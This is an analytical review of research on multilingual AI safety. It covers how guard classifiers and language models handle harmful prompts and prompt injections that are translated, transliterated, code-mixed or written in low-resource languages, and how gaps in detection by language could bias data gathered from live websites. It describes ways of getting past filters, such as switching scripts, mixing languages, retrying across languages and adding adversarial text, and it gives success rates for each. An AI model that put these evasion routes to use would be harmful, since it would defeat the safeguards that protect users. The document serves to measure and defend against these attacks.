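Software wrote the mixed prompts in both of these tests, but people wrote the ones in *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026). Students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab wrote more than 20,000 different prompts for image generators, in any language they liked, and submitted those that led to images they considered harmful. About a fifth of the prompts mix languages. The researchers ran two text filters on mixed prompts and on English versions in which Google Translate had replaced the non-English words.

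| Verdicts on the two versions | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Unsafe in English, safe when mixed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Safe in English, unsafe when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both | 3.33% | 15.66% |

Rastogi and colleagues conclude that mixing languages can get prompts past a filter, noting that 39% of the prompts ShieldGemma flagged in English passed when mixed. But 32% of those it flagged when mixed passed in English. Overall, ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the English prompts and 4.90% of the mixed ones, a difference of about half a point, compared with 0.3 points for Perspective API. If mixing mainly hid harmful content, most of the changes would be from flagged to passed. Changes in both directions are expected if many prompts score close to the threshold and any rewording can push them across.

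The paper does not give the number of prompts compared. If all of the roughly 4,100 mixed prompts were compared, ShieldGemma's verdict changed to safe about 87 times and to unsafe about 64 times. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time, so the evidence for a net effect is weak.

It is also unclear which verdicts were right. The organisers encouraged students to write harmless-looking prompts, so "safe" is often the correct label for the text even if the image was offensive. One prompt asked for a picture of a man holding a rope. It was labelled unsafe only when the word for rope was in Hausa, which is plainly a false alarm.

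The effect is far smaller than in the adversarial tests, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast because a filter that flags only 5% of the English prompts can't lose more than 5 points. In relative terms, ShieldGemma flagged 10% fewer prompts when they were mixed than when they were in English, and Perspective API flagged 1% fewer. In the MultiJail test by Yang and colleagues, the corresponding drops ranged from 3% for MrGuard to 61% for Aegis 2.0. Everyday code-switching may also reduce detection less because it often changes the name of a place or food rather than the words that make a request harmful.

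### The same Bangla prompts in two scripts

In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) tested guards on romanized text. They took 2,049 Bangla prompts, 1,351 of them unsafe, and had a translation model rewrite each one in Latin letters without changing the words. For a third version, they replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The table shows recall before the slash and the false-positive rate after it.

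| Guard | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 42.7% / 1.0% | 39.9% / 1.0% | 48.2% / 19.8% |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5) | 67.3% / 2.3% | 64.8% / 2.4% | 39.6% / 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 69.7% / 10.6% | 67.7% / 9.9% | 37.1% / 4.7% |

Each guard's recall drops by only 2 or 3 points when other languages are mixed in. When the text is romanized, recall drops by 28 points for PolyGuard and 33 for IndicGuard. IndicGuard, built for ten Indian languages, has the best recall on text in Bangla script but the worst on text in Latin letters, so a guard that supports a language evidently doesn't always support every way of writing it.

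Llama Guard 3 flags a fifth of the harmless prompts, despite its apparent improvement. Subtracting the false-positive rate from recall gives a rough measure of how well a guard separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a guard that flags at random would score 0. By this measure, all three guards do worse on romanized Bangla, though their errors differ. Llama Guard 3 falls from 42 to 28 points, PolyGuard from 65 to 34 and IndicGuard from 59 to 32.

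Of the 698 harmless prompts, 576 are customer-support requests that the researchers made from product reviews, and 122 are other kinds of prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 138 harmless romanized prompts, so it must have flagged some ordinary complaints about a purchase.

The recall figures are low partly because the unsafe label includes insults and attempts to extract a model's instructions, which a content-safety guard may not cover. Kabir and colleagues derived the labels from the categories of older datasets. For the most serious requests alone, PolyGuard's recall is 84% in Bangla script and 56% in Latin letters, while Llama Guard 3's is 63% to 64% in both.

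Nobody checked the romanized prompts by hand, but they were readable to at least one large language model, Gemma 4 31B, which missed 47% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 49% in Latin letters. Real users would spell less consistently than a translation model, and the word-by-word replacements in the mixed version can be ungrammatical, so the test prompts may be easier or harder to classify than real messages.

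An experiment with the researchers' own classifier shows that a guard trained on one script may perform much worse on another. The classifier sorts prompts into four levels of severity, and its score is the average F1 across them. When the researchers trained it only on Bangla script, it scored 87% in that script and 39% on romanized prompts. When they trained it only on romanized prompts, it scored 80% on those and 45% in Bangla script. These gaps appeared even though the underlying encoder's pretraining data included pairs of original and transliterated text.

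In the same study, six unguarded language models complied with 36% of the harmful and severe requests in Bangla script and 34% in Latin letters. PolyGuard would have reduced this to 20% in Bangla script and 23% in Latin letters. Llama Guard 3 would have reduced it to 28% in Bangla script and 19% in Latin letters. That was the lowest rate of the three guards on romanized text, but Llama Guard 3 also raised many false alarms.

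False alarms are also the main remaining problem for the guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026). It covers six written forms of Bangla, including romanized and code-mixed text, but still blocks too many harmless prompts in dialect or with irregular spelling.

### Missing tests for Hindi, Arabic and injection detectors

No comparable guard test appears to exist for romanized Hindi or Arabic. The closest evidence comes from tests of general-purpose language models. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested such models on text that mixes English with romanized Indian languages such as Hindi and Tamil, and most scored below 50% at detecting toxic text. If half of the texts were toxic, that is worse than chance, so some of the failures may come from answers in the wrong format.

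Romanization does not always make text harder to judge. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) found language models' verdicts more consistent on Roman Urdu and on Urdu mixed with English than on Urdu in its own script, possibly because text in Latin letters shares more tokens with English. This finding is the opposite of the Bangla result, but it rests on one dataset for each kind of text, and the mixed-language dataset is labeled for emotions rather than harms.

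All of these tests concern harmful subject matter, and no published test seems to have measured an injection detector such as Prompt Guard on code-switched or romanized text in any language. The benchmark by Muhtadi and Tazwar covers indirect injections in Bangla, but only in full machine translation. Since Prompt Guard is a small encoder, the weak transfer between Bangla scripts is a reason to expect problems, but it can't be used to estimate their size.

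### Four ways of rewriting a prompt

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) compared translation, code-switching, transliteration and "translationese" in 18 languages. They measured how often language models refuse requests and did not measure detection by guards. They started from 385 harmful English prompts and tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The percentages in the table are the share of harmful prompts that a model did not refuse.

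| Rewriting | What changes | Examples of results |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The whole prompt | Llama: about 8% in high-resource languages, over 70% in the two lower-resource groups |
| Code-switching | Only the words that make the prompt harmful | Llama: Yoruba 82%, Zulu 85%, Guaraní 46%; Aya: 62%, 62%, 42% |
| Transliteration | The whole prompt, then its script | Llama: Korean 99%, Hindi 99%, Chinese 97%; Aya: Arabic 84% |
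| Translationese | The whole prompt, translated into the language, back to English and into the language again | Llama: Hindi 48%, compared with 15% for plain translation; Aya: Korean 51%, compared with 14% |

Transliteration had the largest effect on high-resource languages that don't use Latin script. The effect of code-switching varied less with a language's resources than the effect of translation did. The patterns were similar in all three models, although the rates differed.

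Ifebi and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever WildGuard did not classify the answer as a refusal, so a rate of 99% can include harmless answers, such as those from a model that misread romanized Chinese. Non-refusals can far outnumber unsafe answers. In an older study, *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024), GPT-4's refusal rate fell from 92% to 13% when the prompts changed from Arabic script to transliteration, but the share of unsafe answers rose only from 2.5% to 12%.

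The transliteration result for Yoruba is also hard to explain. Qwen failed to refuse 75% of the translated Yoruba prompts but none of the transliterated ones, even though Yoruba already uses Latin letters and romanizing it should change little apart from the accents. A conversion error is a plausible cause, so the near-zero rates for other Latin-script languages are doubtful too.

Ifebi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.85 in all but the lowest-resource group of languages, often where the model had complied with harmful prompts. A guard that uses activations could therefore detect some attacks that the model fails to refuse. However, the reported AUCs are for fully translated prompts, so they don't show whether the same method works on code-switched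 or transliterated text.

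## Languages of prompt injections found on live websites

The tests so far used attacks that researchers selected, so they don't show which languages attackers use on real websites. The best evidence on that comes from Perplexity, whose browser agent reads web pages and acts on them for its users. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes 38,675 pairs of pages, each consisting of a page that contains a prompt injection and the same page without it. The agent encountered 32,187 of these injections in normal use. The other 6,488 are synthetic and come from an older benchmark, *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025).

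### How the pages were selected

The collection began with pages the agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. A classifier built on a language model and 25 regular expressions (patterns that match particular strings of characters) picked out the suspicious ones. Chen and colleagues kept all of the roughly 603,000 pages the classifier flagged and up to 3,000 a day that matched an expression. After removing duplicates, they had 1,092,957 candidates.

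Three large language models then judged each page twice. A page stayed in the collection if it got at least four of the six votes for containing an instruction meant to redirect an agent from its task. This left 58,036 pages, or 5.3%.

To protect privacy, another model replaced names, brands and addresses with invented ones and wrote new prose in the page's language. A second model checked the result, and people checked about a tenth of the pages. The researchers then inserted the original injection, word for word, into the rewritten page and kept a copy without it as a control. If a detector flags both copies, it is reacting to something other than the injection. A little over half of the 58,036 pages remained after the rewriting and later checks.

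### Language counts

A page or an injection can have several language labels. The table shows how often some of the 80 listed languages occur. The last column covers only the 9,175 pairs set aside for testing.

| Language | Pages | Injections | Injections in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29,999 | 34,457 | 8,350 |
| Spanish | 2,338 | 1,475 | 314 |
| French | 1,180 | 734 | 158 |
| Russian | 3,210 | 708 | 123 |
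| Portuguese | 1,674 | 670 | 147 |
| German | 653 | 350 | 92 |
| Chinese | 1,486 | 340 | 73 |
| Japanese | 840 | 85 | 17 |
| Korean | 768 | 75 | 18 |
| Arabic | 430 | 68 | 16 |
| Hindi | 365 | 18 | 4 |
| Bengali | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Tamil | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Telugu | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Burmese | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Swahili | 1 | 0 | 0 |

English appears in 89% of the injections, and the other 4,218 contain no English. Jiang and colleagues tested Prompt Guard in ten low-resource languages. These languages occur 160 times as page languages but only four times as injection languages. Two of these four occurrences are in Burmese, one is in Urdu and one is in Marathi. None of these four occurrences is in the test set.

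Two injections are labelled as Zulu, although none of the web pages are. Translating a request into Zulu is a known jailbreak technique, so these may be deliberate attempts to get past a filter, but they could also be labelling errors.

Some of the non-English injections are probably synthetic. In the test set of the older benchmark, 184 of 1,835 attacks belong to a "multilanguage" type, and the published example starts in French and continues in English. At that rate, about 650 of the 6,488 synthetic injections would use a language other than English. Chen and colleagues don't separate the language counts by source, so the number of non-English injections that attackers wrote is uncertain by several hundred.

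In the same data, 969 injections, or 2.5% of the total, have more than one language label. This is the closest thing to field evidence on code-switching, though some of these injections may contain whole passages in two languages rather than mixed sentences. The labels do not record the script, so the table doesn't show whether any of the 18 Hindi injections used Latin letters.

### English injections on pages in other languages

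In 24.4% of the pairs, or about 9,440, the injection shares no language with its page. Chen and colleagues report that the most common mismatch is an English injection on a non-English page, but they don't give a number. The injection and the page can both include English only in the other 29,240 or so pairs. Since 34,457 injections include English, at least 5,200 of them must be on pages without English. That means at least 60% of the 8,676 such pages have an injection that is at least partly in English.

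This is the best evidence that attackers prefer English even when they target a page in another language. They can copy a ready-made English instruction into a forum thread without knowing the forum's language, and most language models follow English instructions well.

This is only partly reassuring for operators of English-trained guards, because the text around an attack may also affect whether a guard catches it. Llama Guard 3 missed nearly all harmful requests when Yang and colleagues placed them between harmless questions in Vietnamese.

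If a page has no English of its own, only the attacked copy contains English, so a detector trained on these pairs could also learn to treat any English passage on a Russian page as suspicious. It would then score well on the benchmark but flag harmless English quotations on real sites. A fairer control would replace the injection with a harmless English passage of the same length.

### No detector scores by language

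Chen and colleagues tested 15 general-purpose models, a classification-only model called Jev 1.13 and their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, but did not publish scores by language. Such scores would mean little for most languages. The test set has four Hindi injections, for example, so a single miss lowers recall in Hindi by 25 points.

The overall scores still set a lower limit on recall for the 825 test injections without English. The test has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean pages that pass:

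recall = 2 × accuracy − 1 + false-positive rate

In the worst case for other languages, all the injections the detector missed were among the 825. The table gives the results for three formats in which an agent may receive a page: HTML, Markdown (a simpler text format), and the accessibility tree (an outline of the page's elements that browsers provide for screen readers).

| Detector | Format | Recall (calculated) | Injections missed (of 9,175) | Minimum recall without English |
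|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 98.0% | 188 | 77% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Markdown | 93.8% | 567 | 31% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Accessibility tree | 91.9% | 744 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 96.5% | 319 | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Markdown | 96.7% | 306 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accessibility tree | 96.1% | 360 | 56% |

On HTML pages, BrowseSafe-Guard can't have done badly on non-English injections as a group. In the other two formats, it could have missed most of them and still had an overall recall above 90%. Its true recall on non-English injections is probably well above these minimums, because it must have missed some English injections too. But the minimums apply only to the group as a whole, much of which is Spanish, so either detector could have missed all 17 Japanese injections in any of the formats.

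The older synthetic benchmark has a score for attacks in other languages. Zhang and colleagues averaged the results of more than 20 detectors for each of 11 attack types. The multilanguage type was the hardest to detect. Its balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless pages that pass) was 76.0%, compared with about 82% for the other ten types. If the harmless pages were the same for every type, this 6-point difference means that recall was about 12 points lower for the multilanguage type.

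Zhang and colleagues conclude that current detectors rely heavily on features of English. That is plausible, but the multilanguage attacks aren't translations of the other attacks, so their wording or placement may also have made them harder to detect. The score also combines all the languages used.

### What the selection could hide

The counts may understate attacks in languages other than English, because an injection could only enter the production data if the classifier flagged its page or a regular expression matched it. If these tools miss attacks in Tamil, the collection will contain no Tamil attacks, however many there are on the web. The later votes could remove false alarms, but they couldn't add pages that both tools had missed.

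Suppose the whole process keeps a share *k*₁ of the injections that contain English and a share *k*₂ of the others. The true ratio of other injections to English ones is then

true ratio = observed ratio × (*k*₁ / *k*₂)

The observed counts are 4,218 non-English injections and 34,457 English ones, so non-English injections make up 11% of the total. If the process kept English injections twice as often as the others, the true non-English share would be 20%. At five times as often it would be 38%, and at ten times 55%. These estimates treat the synthetic pairs as field data, which makes little difference to the argument. A factor of two is plausible, because laboratory tests have found large language gaps in some detectors.

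The correction doesn't help for Bengali or Tamil because their counts are zero, and multiplying zero still gives zero. If the process kept 5% of Bengali injections and the agent had encountered 20 of them, the chance of finding none in the data would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that there were no such attacks.

The bias is probably strongest at the first step. Chen and colleagues don't list the 25 expressions or their languages, or report the classifier's recall by language, but so few patterns are unlikely to cover the 80 languages in their table. A filter can miss most attacks, as Prompt Guard 2 86M did on the older benchmark, where it caught only 22.1%. If Perplexity had used it to collect those pages, the data would lack almost four fifths of the attacks. The six votes probably added less bias, because large models have recognized translated attacks well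 in other tests. Rewriting may have removed more pages in languages that the rewriting model handles poorly, but the paper doesn't report losses by language.

For every 100 pages in Spanish, the data contain 63 injections in Spanish. The equivalent figure is 22 for Russian, 10 for Japanese and 5 for Hindi. These differences are consistent with two explanations. Attackers on Japanese sites may prefer English more strongly than those on Spanish sites, or the tools may recognize Spanish attacks, which share an alphabet and many words with English, more easily than Japanese ones.

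The page counts also can't be converted into rates, because they cover only pages with an injection and the paper doesn't report how many pages the agent read in each language. If the agent's users rarely open Swahili pages, one Swahili page with an injection could reflect a low rate or a high one.

A detector trained on this collection may miss Tamil injections, because the training pairs contain Tamil pages but no Tamil injections, so all the Tamil text in them is harmless. If Perplexity then uses that detector to choose the next year's data, Tamil injections may be missing again.

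### Scans of the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched the web directly instead of relying on what an agent happened to read. It scanned 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 fixed phrases. The phrases came from research papers, industry reports and published attacks, with variants made by swapping in other verbs and nouns. Common Crawl and two search engines for internet-connected servers yielded 31,206 matches, and manual review confirmed 15,387 of them as injections.

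This method depends on language even more than a classifier does, because a search for an English phrase can't find a Tamil sentence, while a classifier trained on English may still recognize a Tamil attack. Khodayari and colleagues considered classifiers too slow for so many pages. The example phrases and the ten most common templates in their study are all in English. They acknowledge that their search may miss injections in other languages, and they call their counts a lower bound.

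In this scan, 54 templates account for 95% of the confirmed injections, which fits the idea that people copy ready-made English text. But a search for fixed phrases tends to find copies of known templates, so the true variety is probably greater. The English results of the scan and of the Perplexity data don't independently confirm each other, since both depend on tools that may work best in English.

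Threat reports from companies have the same limitation. Google also searched Common Crawl, which it describes as a collection from the English-speaking web. According to SecurityWeek, Google looked for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. The search phrases listed in Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* are all in English. Searches like these would mostly find English injections, even if every company named the language of each one it found.

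Some attackers already try to evade detection. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, documents disguised injections on live sites, according to Khodayari and colleagues. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that scripts on the company's own platform contained hidden instructions aimed at its detection systems. Such attackers have a reason to try other languages if English stops working, so the current mix of languages may change.

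### What a random sample would add

People who know the language could find injections that the filters miss by reading randomly chosen pages, whether or not a detector flagged them. But the Common Crawl scan found injections on only 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 per million. If speakers check *n* random pages and find no injection, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that Tamil pages have fewer than 8 per million, they would have to read about 375,000 pages without finding one.

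A two-step design would need far less reading. A large multilingual model could screen a random sample of the pages that the production tools passed as harmless, and speakers of each language could check everything it flagged plus a small random share of the rest. Suppose, as an **invented example**, that the production tools found 18 Hindi injections and that a random 1% of the unflagged Hindi pages contained two more. That would suggest the tools missed about 200 in total, so their recall in Hindi would be about 18/218, or 8%. An estimate based on two finds would be very rough, but it would measure recall on real attacks. The agent's operator is in the best position to do this, because it can count the pages read in each language and knows which ones its tools let through.

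Sampling only hidden text would take less work but would miss many attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that 87% of injections on the public web were invisible to human readers, but in the Perplexity data most injections are in paragraphs, user comments and shared documents, where an injection looks like any other sentence in the page's language.

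## How the protected models behave across languages

A missed attack does harm only if the model behind the guard understands it and does what it asks. If a guard misses a share *m* of the attacks in a language, and the model follows a share *f* of those that reach it, then

share of attacks that succeed = *m* × *f*

With the **invented numbers** below, the guard misses three times as many attacks in the second language as in English, but fewer of them succeed.

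| Invented example | Guard misses | Model follows | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Second language | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Second language, after a model upgrade | 60% | 40% | 24% |

In the last row, the operator keeps the same guard but switches to a model that is better at reading the second language, and four times as many attacks succeed.

The follow rate has to be measured on the attacks that the guard misses, since these may differ from the rest. Suppose that translation garbles 40 of 100 attacks, and that the guard lets all of these through and catches 80% of the other 60, so it misses 52 in total. If the model follows half of the intact attacks and none of the garbled ones, six attacks succeed. Multiplying the guard's overall miss rate of 52% by the model's overall follow rate of 30% would give almost 16.

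Kabir and colleagues ran the same Bangla prompts through both guards and models, but most studies test only one of the two. Combining a guard's miss rate from one study with the rate at which a model follows attacks in another gives, at best, a rough estimate of how often attacks succeed against the two together.

### MultiJail in 2023

MultiJail, which several researchers have used to test guards, was originally made to test models. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They collected 315 harmful prompts in English and had native speakers translate them into nine languages. They called a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. The table shows how often two OpenAI models gave unsafe answers.

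| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

The low-resource average covers only Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. ChatGPT's rate was 28.3% in Bengali, so it averaged about 8% in the other two, which is lower than in the medium-resource languages. GPT-4's rate averaged about 9% in Swahili and Javanese, so its pattern doesn't depend on Bengali.

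When Deng and colleagues added a well-known English jailbreak text to each prompt, ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to 72% in English and 81% in the other languages, and GPT-4's rose to 28% and 41%. These rates varied little with how well-resourced the language was.

An attacker can also try one language after another. GPT-4 gave an unsafe answer in at least one of the nine languages for 27.3% of the prompts. Nine independent attempts at its English rate would have succeeded for at most about 8% of them, so changing the language helped. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which counts successes the same way for AI agents, also reports a combined rate well above that of any single language. A model with a good average can therefore be easy to attack through its weakest language.

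### The same prompts on newer models

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models, most of them much newer. The unsafe rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones, which this time included English. They conclude that the gap has largely closed for frontier models. Both rates are far higher than in 2023, perhaps because of stricter judging, so the smaller gap doesn't mean models have become safer in Swahili or Bengali.

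The reported p-value for the 2.3-point difference is 0.24, which is not statistically significant. The two groups contain about 57,000 responses, and if the test had treated these as independent, the difference would be highly significant. The test may have used averages rather than individual responses.

The gap was at most 1.5 points in either direction for nine of the 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It was 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for the small Korean model EXAONE 3.5 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Almost all of the average gap comes from the last three.

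Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, also found that translation alone now rarely works. They sent MultiJail prompts to seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of prompts in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. They contrast these results with a rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili in 2023. However, Deng and colleagues' published averages imply a rate of at most 16.5% for plain requests in Swahili, so the 83.49% must come from tests that added jailbreak text. The improvement on plain requests is therefore much smaller than the comparison suggests.

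### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An unsafe answer in Javanese may be due to a weak model, a difficult prompt, the language or a bad translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a statistical method from exam design. They tested 16 closed models with different settings for randomness, which made 61 configurations in total. They gave each configuration MultiJail's prompts in all ten languages, ten times each, and collected about 1.9 million responses.

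They estimate the probability of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

The four main quantities are the model's general robustness (*θ*), the prompt's difficulty in English (*β*), the extra difficulty of the language as a whole (*γ*) and the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language (*τ*). The other two are *δ*, which adjusts a model's robustness for each language, and *α*, which measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, *γ*, *τ* and *δ* are zero.

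In an invented example, *α* = 1, *θ* = 2 and *β* = 0.5, so the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(1.5), or 82%. If the language adds 0.3, the prompt's own problem in that language adds 1.2 and *δ* stays at zero, the probability falls to σ(0), or 50%. Most of this loss comes from one prompt, so developers should examine it before concluding that the model is unsafe in the whole language.

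Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Most models appear in four configurations, so these are probably only six or seven separate models, four of them versions of Grok. GPT models were often most vulnerable in Swahili or Javanese, as one would expect from the older studies.

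The reversal is clearest for Grok, with an unsafe rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the prompts and found this in only 2.2% of its answers. After they corrected for it, the English rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher than the rates in the low-resource languages. DeepSeek's reversal is less certain because its unsafe rate is only about 3%, and the language model that judged the answers disagreed with human raters on 3% to 7% of a sample.

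On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but the list included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. Whether a configuration does worst in English evidently depends on the prompts as well as the model.

Some prompts still caused particular problems in low-resource languages. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts were harder than the language's general effect could explain, as were 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other languages. Prompts about theft and weapons were prominent among the worst cases. A few were mistranslated, such as "hot-wire a car" rendered as "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*. Models were also less consistent over the ten attempts in low-resource languages. Testing each prompt only once can miss this inconsistency, and an attacker can exploit it by repeating the prompt.

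### Plain requests and jailbreaks

The language that is safest for plain requests may not be safest against jailbreaks. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages, using plain requests from HarmBench and two published jailbreak methods. One method restates the request as a logical formula, and the other surrounds it with adversarial text optimized for GPT-4o. The table gives average unsafe rates for five of the languages, calculated from the results for each model.

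| Language | Plain request | Logical formula | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.2% | 57.8% | 59.3% |
| Chinese | 8.8% | 50.7% | 69.8% |
| Bengali | 26.9% | 42.1% | 71.4% |
| Swahili | 24.3% | 39.3% | 67.8% |
| Telugu | 31.5% | 29.0% | 54.2% |

Telugu has the highest rate for plain requests and the lowest for both jailbreaks. Atil and colleagues suggest that models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks in high-resource languages because they understand unusual prompts better in those languages. The results for the logical-formula jailbreak fit this explanation, but the adversarial-text jailbreak worked better in Bengali and Swahili than in English.

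That average also combines opposite patterns. With the adversarial text, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 15% of requests in English and 82% in Bengali, while Qwen2.5 7B gave them to 99% in English and 58% in Telugu. GPT-4o can read Bengali well enough to comply, but a small model may fail to follow the attack in Telugu. The researchers counted unsafe answers separately from irrelevant or incoherent ones, so a model that gives many of the latter looks safer.

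Atil and colleagues also tried checks on the models' answers, which might stop an attack that an input guard has missed. A small classifier trained on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests reached an F1 of up to 0.89 on answers to jailbreaks, but only 0.68 on other models' answers to plain requests. Asking the models to verify their own answers helped the stronger ones most. It removed 67% to 94% of GPT-4o's unsafe answers to logical formulas, depending on the language. For Qwen2.5 7B in English, however, it raised the unsafe rate on plain requests from 11.5% to 27.5%.

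In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues compared English and Korean, which Deng and colleagues class as medium-resource. Korean speakers translated more than 1,200 jailbreak prompts about subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud. Across 14 models, the Korean answers scored about 10 points lower for harmful content. The researchers then removed the jailbreak wording and made the same requests directly. The five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but five open models complied more often, by 6.0 points.

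The jailbreaks may have been less effective in Korean because red-teamers had refined them in English, mostly against American models, and translation can disrupt the details that made them work. An attacker who refined a jailbreak in Korean from the start would avoid this problem. Some models also refused harmless requests up to twice as often in Korean as in English, so part of the apparent safety came from refusing more requests of all kinds.

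### Low success rates without safety

A model that can't answer properly in a language will produce few harmful answers in it. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the attack success rate against Aya 101, an older multilingual model, was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but the model's comprehension score in Yoruba was only 0.28. Against GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. *TukaBench* (2026) reports that when prompts are in African languages, outright refusals become less common and answers that neither refuse nor comply become much more common.

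An attack that fails when the model answers in the language of the prompt can succeed when the model answers in another language. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) made a model answer Punjabi prompts in English, and attacks succeeded substantially more often. An attacker can also ask for an English answer, so a test that accepts only answers in the language of the prompt may underestimate the risk.

Marx and Dunaiski argue that translation quality is the critical factor. In multi-turn conversations, machine-translated attacks succeeded 46% of the time in isiXhosa and 49% in isiZulu, compared with 73% in English. The two languages with the lowest rates also produced more gibberish. Success correlated strongly with translation quality (*r* = 0.87 to 0.92).

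The researchers then had native speakers correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves. Attack success rose by 12 points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu, which the researchers attribute to better translation. But it also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation. The speakers adapted their messages to the model's replies, which could explain much of the gain in every language.

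*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, takes the more traditional view that models are significantly more vulnerable in low-resource languages. It cites a 2023 test in which translating prompts into these languages got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time. Deng and colleagues measured only 10% for the same model, so the 2023 test probably counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of several languages.

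Many small open models still give more unsafe answers to plain requests in low-resource languages than in English. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 6% of HarmBench requests in English and 50% in Telugu, and it also had the largest gap when Lee and colleagues repeated the MultiJail test. Newer closed models often have small gaps and sometimes do worse in English. The effect of language is even harder to predict for jailbreaks, because the same attack can become stronger in Bengali against one model and weaker in Telugu against another. Operators therefore have to test the model they use, and repeat the test after an upgrade.

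### When human and model judges disagree

Most of these studies use a language model to decide which answers are harmful, and its errors can differ between languages. The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, examined this problem. National AI safety institutes and other public bodies tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. A language model judged every answer, and human annotators reviewed its verdicts.

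Human evaluators judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model had which score. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points. The exception was privacy, where the English score was below that of the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

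The human and model judges disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. Scarce data can't be the only reason, since Japanese and French have plenty. Most often, an answer began with a warning but still gave the harmful information, and the model judge accepted it as safe. These errors make a model look safer than it is. If they are more common in Japanese than in English, they can also hide a real safety gap between the two languages.

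Human verdicts are imperfect too, because most languages had few annotators, who sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw the same answer again. The institutes also used only one set of answers per language.

### Prompt injections in other languages

The joint test is one of the few sources on how models handle injections in low-resource languages. The models did worst overall in its jailbreak category, which consists of 251 prompts from a Meta benchmark for prompt injection, including attempts to override earlier instructions or extract a password. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. But the testers put the system's instructions and the attack into a single message, so the model couldn't use separate channels to determine which to obey. The results therefore may not carry over to an agent that reads a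 malicious web page.

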